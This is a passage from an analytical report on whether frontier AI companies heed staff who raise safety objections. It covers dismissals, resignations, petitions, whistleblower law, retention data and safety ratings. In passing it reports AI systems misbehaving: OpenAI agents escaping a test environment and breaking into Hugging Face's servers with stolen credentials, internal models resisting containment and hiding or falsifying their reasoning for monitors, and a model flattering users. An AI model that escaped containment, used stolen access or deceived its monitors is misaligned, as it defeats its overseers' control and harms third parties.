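| Ranking | Audits to find underperformers; quota unknown | 15–20% below expectations in large teams, midyear 2025 | About 6% low performers across Google in 2022; use at DeepMind unknown | Pay by level; ranking within levels unknown |
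| Dismissals | More than 500 data staff in 2025; about 60 image and video staff by November 2026 | About 3,700 for performance in 2025; 10% of staff laid off in May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Senior departures | All eleven co-founders | LeCun and much of the old Llama group | Shazeer, Jumper, Silver and Dean | Some safety researchers; all seven founders still there in 2025 |
| Models | Far behind in March 2026, near the top in August, outside the first six in October | Weak in 2025, competitive by October 2026 | Three missed deadlines, then sixth in October 2026 | First in October 2026 |
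| Known safety failures | Praise of Hitler; sexualised images, some apparently of children | Chatbot rules on children; Instagram takeovers | Late safety reports | Unintended actions on real websites; slow detection |
| Did staff warn of them first? | Yes, about the images | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effect of ranking on safety | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

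## What happened when employees objected

Safety staff at X warned managers that Grok's image tools could produce illegal pictures, and xAI released the tools anyway. Employees have also objected to decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some of those decisions changed.

An objection can turn out differently for the employee who made it than for the decision she objected to. A company can treat her well but ignore her objection, or fire her and then do what she asked.

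### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever until he resigned in May 2024. The year before, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

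Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company still dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. His bosses had heard his objections but spent the computing power on other things. He had evidently been able to argue with them while he worked there, so fear of speaking up doesn't explain this failure.

That same week, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. Within a week, OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former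 employees from their promises.

This objection succeeded, although Leike's had failed. The demand was specific, the evidence was in writing, and OpenAI gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Leike had wanted computing power that every other team also wanted.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on what they called a right to warn. About half signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the signers asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

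OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate. It had also formed a Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, according to VentureBeat, which reprinted the letter in full. Zico Kolter now chairs the committee. Leike's resignation may have hastened its creation, but OpenAI announced it together with the news that it was training its next frontier model, which was a separate reason to create one. No frontier company appears to have accepted the letter's hardest demand, which concerned confidential information.

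### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard tests had looked good and trial users had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

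OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Its managers had to decide whether to trust good metrics or a few people's impressions, and they trusted the metrics. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

The testers spoke up and there is no sign that anyone punished them, so psychological safety was not the problem. OpenAI overrode their warning because nobody could quantify it, roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts for work that an employer can't measure. OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It made these changes after the public complained, so the testers' objections influenced later launches only because this one went wrong.

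Testers may feel that something is off about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. The managers' decision is hard to judge fairly without knowing how often the testers' doubts had been right before, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that figure.

### Petitions and pressure in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About a week later, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

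*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the petition's first count as 1,134 signers, which later rose to 1,171. The 2024 right-to-warn letter had 13. The increase may not mean that employees feel more able to speak out, because the 2024 signers wanted concessions from their employers, while the 2026 signers asked the US government for a way to pace AI, which many of their employers also wanted. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed the petition.

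Signing a petition takes little courage when the chief executive has signed it too. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg published an objection the same day, arguing that talk of doom and centralised control was the greater danger, and Meta's chief scientist signed anyway. Huxiu also mentions critics who suspect that the leading companies have fallen behind and are trying to use regulation to change the rules.

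Staff also pressed executives less publicly. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), relaying New York Times reporting, describes employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google organising through internal channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some urged their executives to pause development. Employees might use encrypted chats because they fear their bosses, or because people from rival companies have no other place to talk.

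Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, credits this loose movement with getting Brockman to scrap a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

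The cancelled donation is the clearest of these results, because the criticism was public and aimed at that group. The change on regulation has other possible causes. Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and that companies wanted to shape rules they could no longer avoid. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. None of these results is a safety decision in the narrow sense, such as delaying a release or expanding a safety team.

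Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. The most sought-after have received pay offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. This fits tournament theory. Junior testers may be the ones who find a flaw, but they don't have the protection that scarcity gives these researchers.

### Google's defence contracts

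In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons.

Later protests achieved less. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying the employees had disrupted its offices. The following month, about 200 people at DeepMind signed an internal letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Time reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025. In 2026 Nolan still listed a dispute with staff over defence contracts among DeepMind's problems.

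Google's leaders may have become less tolerant of protest, but staff also had less bargaining power by 2025 than in 2018. In 2018 the company had few military customers to lose. By 2025 its competitors were selling AI to the armed forces, so if Google had refused the work, another company would have done it.

Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials earlier in 2026. Employees probably found it easier to resist a military customer because the company was already in conflict with the government.

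### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

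In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

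Coxon quit two months before his shares would have vested, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This makes it hard to argue that he objected for money. Former colleagues supported him publicly while still employed by Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger thought that Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence.

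Few companies would let a senior employee write that, so it is strong evidence that people at Anthropic can object openly, at least if they are as senior as Hubinger. In an internal chat that the New York Times saw, one employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "This is what we've all been saying". So Anthropic's staff had discussed the danger freely among themselves while the company kept building.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported Amodei's argument that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he had signed the petition on pacing in July, so Coxon can't have given him the idea. The resignation may have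 affected when he made the argument and how forcefully.

Politicians reacted more visibly. Lawmakers called for new rules within two days, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which also called representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to the hearing. He had left Anthropic by then, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen to a current employee who testified against the company.

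### OpenAI's dismissals in October

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

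OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

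The three published their side on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a different explanation for each case:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while he worked on it.
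- Balesni was negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable to humans. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

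They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September. They pointed out that the leak had damaged their own work.

In OpenAI's favor, the letter confirms that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her and that the other two shared information with outsiders. A company whose models can break into other people's computers has good reason to be strict about secrets, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish details about people it has dismissed. But if the three have described their cases fairly, dismissal without warning was a very harsh response. OpenAI could have answered them by naming the rules they broke without describing the incidents.

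Both sides could be partly right. Managers might have chosen to enforce a real but long-ignored rule against colleagues who had become inconvenient. The reason for the dismissals remains uncertain without the written policy from August and evidence of whether others who shared similar material kept their jobs.

In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner's account, discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, is much like Balesni's. He said he had shared a document with outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that he had earlier annoyed his bosses by sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

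In early 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Companies sometimes have to dismiss people who have raised concerns, and any one of these cases could be unrelated to the employee's objections. But when there are several, staff are more likely to see a connection between objecting and being fired, whether or not there is one.

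### Would the dismissals silence others?

Korbak and colleagues claim that the firings have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. According to the letter, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Unless employees know exactly which rule the three broke, their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators altogether.

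The three had every reason to think so, and they were writing only a week after they left. Their account of an open culture before October is also hard to reconcile with what Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024). He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over its publication. OpenAI may have become more open between 2024 and 2026, or safety staff may always feel free to speak until they learn that they are not.

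OpenAI could test the claim by using its records to count the safety concerns employees raised each month before and after 1 October, then comparing the change with that at another company over the same months. A fall would be worrying, but it could also mean that there was less to report, as Edmondson's study of nurses showed. The share of reports made anonymously might be more informative, because frightened employees would want to hide their names.

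The three were most worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit auditors' access. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR and three other groups would work inside the company. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The letter may have helped hold OpenAI to its promise, or OpenAI may have meant to keep it all along.

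The dismissals are a poor test of whether objections change decisions, because the letter doesn't describe a launch or policy that the three had opposed before OpenAI fired them. Two of them had helped with an investigation that embarrassed the company, which may have annoyed someone, but that was assigned work rather than an objection.

### The models that staff don't want released

People at OpenAI kept talking to reporters after October, but anonymously. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some appeared to hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who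 monitor them.

The news story had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot, but the two companies have thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Several employees said executives had lost touch with the danger and might put profit first. Yet the same executives have said alarming things publicly, and Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and that it may hold back even when this is costly.

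These are the kind of safety decisions the wider claim is about, and they went at least partly the way worried employees wanted. Outsiders can't tell how much the employees influenced them, because the companies had just had serious incidents that would have alarmed executives even if no researcher had spoken up. The most worried employees asked the companies to stop training, but the companies have not done so.

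Keeping a model inside the company would also solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's spokesperson said that doing so doesn't make the model safe, and the Hugging Face break-in supports this because unreleased models were responsible.

### What protects people who object

Most objections begin inside a company, so its own policy on raising concerns matters first. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy that promises not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns in good faith. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches and ruled out agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises are useful, but the company that makes them also investigates the complaints and can change the rules.

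California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees rights that a company can't withdraw. It covers employees of frontier model developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

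An employee who meets these conditions can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish her for reporting or make her sign away the right to do so. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who reported every month and officers and directors every quarter.

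SB 53 probably protects the engineer who finds, just before a launch, that a model helps people break into computers, if she believes the damage could be on that scale and tells her manager or the attorney general. It doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off would have had no claim, because flattery isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The law probably didn't cover Coxon either, because he worked on pretraining, and a post on X is not one of its reporting channels. Korbak's job may well have qualified, but METR is not a federal authority.

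Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities. But much of what alarms AI researchers, such as companies racing their competitors, is legal.

Federal law is narrower still. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. This now matters at Anthropic, which has sold shares to the public. An engineer there might be protected if she reported that the company had misled investors about a model's safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission also bars agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements did this, according to the Washington Post.

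Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the company has broken no law, but it does not appear to have passed. One proposal under consideration in New York City would give whistleblowers a share of any fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). That would make up for some lost pay, but only if the authorities find a violation and collect the fine.

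### How to read dissent and silence

| Objection | Channel | Result for the objector | Result for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, on resources for safety | Internal argument, then resignation | Moved to Anthropic | OpenAI closed the team |
| Kokotajlo, on exit agreements | Refusal to sign; press reports | Free to criticise OpenAI | OpenAI dropped the terms within a week |
| Testers, on GPT-4o | Internal testing | No known penalty | OpenAI launched, then withdrew the update and changed its process |
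| Google staff, on Project Maven | Petition and resignations | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract end, but later dropped its ban on weapons |
| OpenAI researchers, on a political donation | Public criticism | No known penalty | Brockman cancelled it |
| Coxon, on the race to superintelligence | Resignation and public posts | Gave up unvested shares | Anthropic kept training; Amodei repeated his call for a slower pace |
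| Korbak and colleagues, on outside auditors | Letter after dismissal | Already dismissed | OpenAI went ahead with embedded auditors |

How a company treats an employee who objects is a poor guide to whether it changes its decision. Nobody seems to have punished the GPT-4o testers, but their objections failed, while Kokotajlo expected to lose a fortune and OpenAI gave way. Objections were most successful when the company had little to lose by giving way or when many outsiders were watching. No employee's warning in these cases stopped a model before its launch.

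That last point may only reflect which objections become public. Suppose that employees at a company raise 100 objections in a year. Managers accept 70, and one of those reaches the press. They reject 30, and six of those reach the press, because people whose concerns managers rejected have more reason to complain. Outsiders would see one success in seven cases, a rate of 14%, when the true rate is 70%. At a company with frightened staff, employees might raise only ten objections, all without success, and only one might become public, so the company would look much more harmonious to outsiders.

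Mira Murati's account of checking Altman's assurance became public only because of a lawsuit. Such successes are rarely reported, and there may be hundreds of similar cases in which somebody asked for another week of testing and got it.

Open dissent can mean that a company tolerates objections, or that people went public because its internal channels had failed. At Anthropic in September it probably meant both. Staff could speak freely in the chat and under their own names, as Achiam had once done to Musk in person, but the danger they described remained. The Columbia engineers were in a similar position.

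Employees' silence is just as ambiguous. Former OpenAI employees said little before May 2024, and some had signed a promise to keep quiet. An outsider who didn't know this might have concluded that they had left on good terms. At another company, employees may say nothing because managers fix problems early, because everyone shares the same beliefs, or because nobody has noticed anything wrong.

These cases also provide very little evidence about performance ranking. None of the published accounts mentions a grade or a quota, and OpenAI cited the handling of information as the reason for the October dismissals. A low grade would punish an objector less visibly than firing her, and she would find it much harder to prove that it was a punishment. Leadership clearly mattered more, since executives decided whether to spend computing power on safety, release the GPT-4o update and keep working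 with METR. But OpenAI's prominence in the table is weak evidence that its leaders are worse than those at other companies, because reporters cover it more closely and many of its former employees talk publicly.

A better measure would be the share of all internal objections that changed a decision, including those that never became public. Large developers already have some of the necessary records, because SB 53 requires them to track anonymous reports and tell their directors what happened to each. A company could publish yearly totals without naming anyone.

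## Retention figures, surveys and safety ratings

Lawsuits and press reports cover only some of what happens inside an AI company, so figures for whole companies should be a fairer test of whether leadership style and performance ranking matter. Several organisations now publish figures on staff retention at the leading companies and on how seriously those companies seem to take safety, but hardly anyone has surveyed the employees.

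### Who stays and who leaves

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

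SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, so it counted anyone who left without updating their profile as still employed. It excluded xAI because the company was too new, and it counted everyone at Meta because Meta's AI staff have no separate company page. Meta laid off about 21,000 people in late 2022 and 2023. If SignalFire used the same hiring period for every company, Meta's retention figure would include many of those people, so it is weak evidence of whether AI researchers wanted to stay.

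Anthropic was a small company in early 2023. If its retention figure is based on 150 people, chance could easily move it by six percentage points either way, so its lead over DeepMind could be due to chance. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to explain that way.

Anthropic's 80% retention over two years means it lost about 11% of its people a year, and OpenAI's 67% means it lost about 18%. SignalFire (2026) put yearly turnover among engineers at twelve large American technology companies at about 9%. By that standard even Anthropic's retention was unremarkable, although new employees tend to leave sooner than long-serving ones. SignalFire gave no retention rates for individual AI companies in the 2026 report, but it did report that recruiters and other human-resources staff make up 9.2% of the workforce at six frontier labs, a higher share than at large technology companies.

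Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these people for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind hired about 12 for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

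These ratios of hires to departures reflect growth as well as retention. Suppose two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 11 and 2, even though both kept 90% of their researchers.

Nolan also gives growth rates, which allow a rough correction. Anthropic's technical staff grew by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. A company that grows by 152% while hiring 22 people for each one who leaves must lose about 7% of its opening headcount in a year (1.52 ÷ 21). The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). OpenAI's loss rate is therefore about three times Anthropic's, rather than four times. The growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025, so both percentages are approximate.

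Company size distorts the figures on moves between companies too. SignalFire reported that engineers were 8 times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. If these are simple counts of people, a large company will lose more people to a small one than it gains from it, even when neither is more attractive. For example, if one company has 2,000 engineers, the other has 400, and 2% of each group switch, the larger company loses 40 people and the smaller one loses 8. SignalFire acknowledged that some of the DeepMind gap was to be expected for this reason.

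Large losses can also reflect ordinary annual turnover. Zeki counts 29 authors on DeepMind's 2021 AlphaFold2 paper, and 13 of them have since left the company. That is nearly half the team over five years, or about 11% a year, the same rate as at Anthropic in SignalFire's data.

### Why they leave

A LinkedIn profile shows that someone left a company, but not whether they were dismissed, took a better-paid job or disliked their manager. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the recent departures were due to competitors' cash offers, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, falling morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Nolan doesn't report performance ranking as a reason.

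One decision by DeepMind's leaders visibly changed its research culture. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened internal review of papers and was holding back some work on generative AI for six months so that competitors couldn't benefit from it. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened at about the same time. A former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

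This fits the view that researchers value freedom and leave when they lose it. But competitors were also raising their offers during those months, and Zeki's data can't separate the two explanations.

People also stay for reasons unrelated to culture. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep their researchers. These agreements stop people from joining a competitor for a time. California doesn't enforce them, but British courts will enforce reasonable ones, so London contracts may partly explain DeepMind's 78%. Anthropic employees who expect their shares to multiply in value have a good reason to stay even if they have a bad manager.

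None of these figures separates safety staff from everyone else, and a company-wide rate can hide heavy losses in a small group. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 200 work on safety. If half the safety staff and a tenth of everyone else leave, overall retention is 88%. If a tenth of each group leaves, it is 90%.

### Surveys of employees

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier AI companies on whether they can speak up, know how to report a concern or trust their leaders. The closest attempt is an anonymous questionnaire from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to report risks. AIWI has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to fill it in. Coventry University helped develop the questionnaire, and the university's ethics board approved the questions.

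The questionnaire covers what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they would use. AIWI tries to keep out impostors by recruiting through particular entry points and including trivial questions only an insider could answer. It plans to publish a report but has not announced results, the number of replies or a response rate.

This survey would not be representative even with many replies, because employees choose whether to take part. Someone with a grievance has more reason to spend 15 minutes on it, while someone who is frightened may not trust a promise of anonymity. These biases skew the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger. AIWI also lets people leave out their employer's name and says it won't rank companies. That removes a reason to make an employer look good or bad, but it also means the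 survey can't show whether staff feel safer under one chief executive than another.

Recruiting a proper sample would require the companies' help, which at least one seems unlikely to give. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels. A few insiders also said in interviews that they don't know their company's procedure and feel uncomfortable asking about it. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that researchers should test whether employees know about a channel before asking whether they trust it.

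The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has proposed a standard for such surveys. In its twice-yearly ratings, it describes best practice as at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Its published evidence on nine companies includes no such survey.

A company could meet that standard without having a healthy culture, because the result depends on who replies. If 40% of employees answer and 70% of those say they feel safe, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone who didn't reply is afraid, to 88%, if none of them are. A small safety team's answers would also barely change the company-wide average, even though its members are the most likely to have something alarming to report.

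### Grading what companies promise

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, which describes how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

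The risk governance scores, which cover who makes safety decisions and who checks them, are the most relevant to leadership. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. On risk culture, a part of governance, eight of the twelve companies reportedly scored 10% or lower. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, made the strongest commitments to let staff speak up, though G42's result needs some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

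Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded documents. Their grades would therefore underrate a company with excellent habits but a short framework, and overrate one that ignored its promises. xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a report on them. An earlier draft had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, left them out.

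Low scores for vague wording are also hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", because nobody can hold a company to "we may consider". But California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording even if its engineers are careful.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks, with seven outside experts grading nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of its six areas, current harms, includes behaviour, such as how models perform on safety tests and how companies respond to incidents. Anthropic came first overall with 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and xAI came seventh with 0.65.

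Most of the remaining evidence is what companies publish or tell the institute, which can't check their claims. The institute says its focus on practices that companies can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute itself, since companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence.

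The index shows that a company's whistleblowing policy can differ widely from its practice. The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether a confidentiality agreement can silence them. Meta got a respectable 4.7. But it has also enforced an agreement that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. Each breach carries a $50,000 fine. The reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade because of such cases.

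AIWI publishes its own ratings of whistleblowing systems, but it stresses that the ratings cover only how open companies are about their policies and results. They don't cover a company's culture or history of retaliation.

Changes in the index can also mislead. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put only 0.19 points between fourth place and eighth, so a small change in the grades could reorder half the list. xAI's score did fall substantially, from 1.17 to 0.65, but this was also the first time it did not return the questionnaire, so some of the fall may reflect missing answers rather than worse safety.

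| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% | Not measured |
| People hired per leaver (Nolan) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in mid-2026 | 3 in 2025 | No figure |
| Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
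| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

### How little five companies can prove

Suppose someone ranked these five companies by how harshly they treat low performers, then by how safe they are, and the two orders matched. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to order five companies. If harshness and safety were unrelated, each order would be equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. A perfect reversal would be just as striking, so a researcher who didn't predict the direction beforehand has to count both, which raises the chance to 2 in 120, or 1.7%.

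If one pair of neighbours has swapped places, the chance of a result at least this good rises. Four orders are one such swap away from a perfect match, and another four are one swap away from a perfect reversal. Including the perfect match and reversal, that makes 10 orders in 120, or 8.3%. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%, so with five companies only a perfect match or reversal meets that threshold.

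Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute rank the five companies in the same order on safety, except that Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind and the institute puts it just behind. Two unrelated rankings would come at least this close to matching, or to being exact opposites, 8.3% of the time. These two also aren't independent, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators for one of its six areas.

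SignalFire's retention figures cover only four of the companies, leaving out xAI. With four companies, no result can reach the usual standard for statistical significance, because even a perfect match or reversal happens by chance in 2 of 24 orders, or 8.3%. The companies' order on retention differs from their order on the safety index by one swap, and chance would produce a match or reversal at least this close a third of the time. Their order on retention exactly matches their order on whistleblowing policy, but this is weak evidence because only 0.3 points separate the top three policies.

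Trying more measures also makes a chance match more likely. A researcher who compared ten unrelated measures of culture with one safety rating would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one that put five companies in the same order as the rating, or in exactly the opposite order. Nobody can yet make the comparison that matters most here, because outsiders don't know how strictly most of these companies rank their researchers.

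### Why a match would not show a cause

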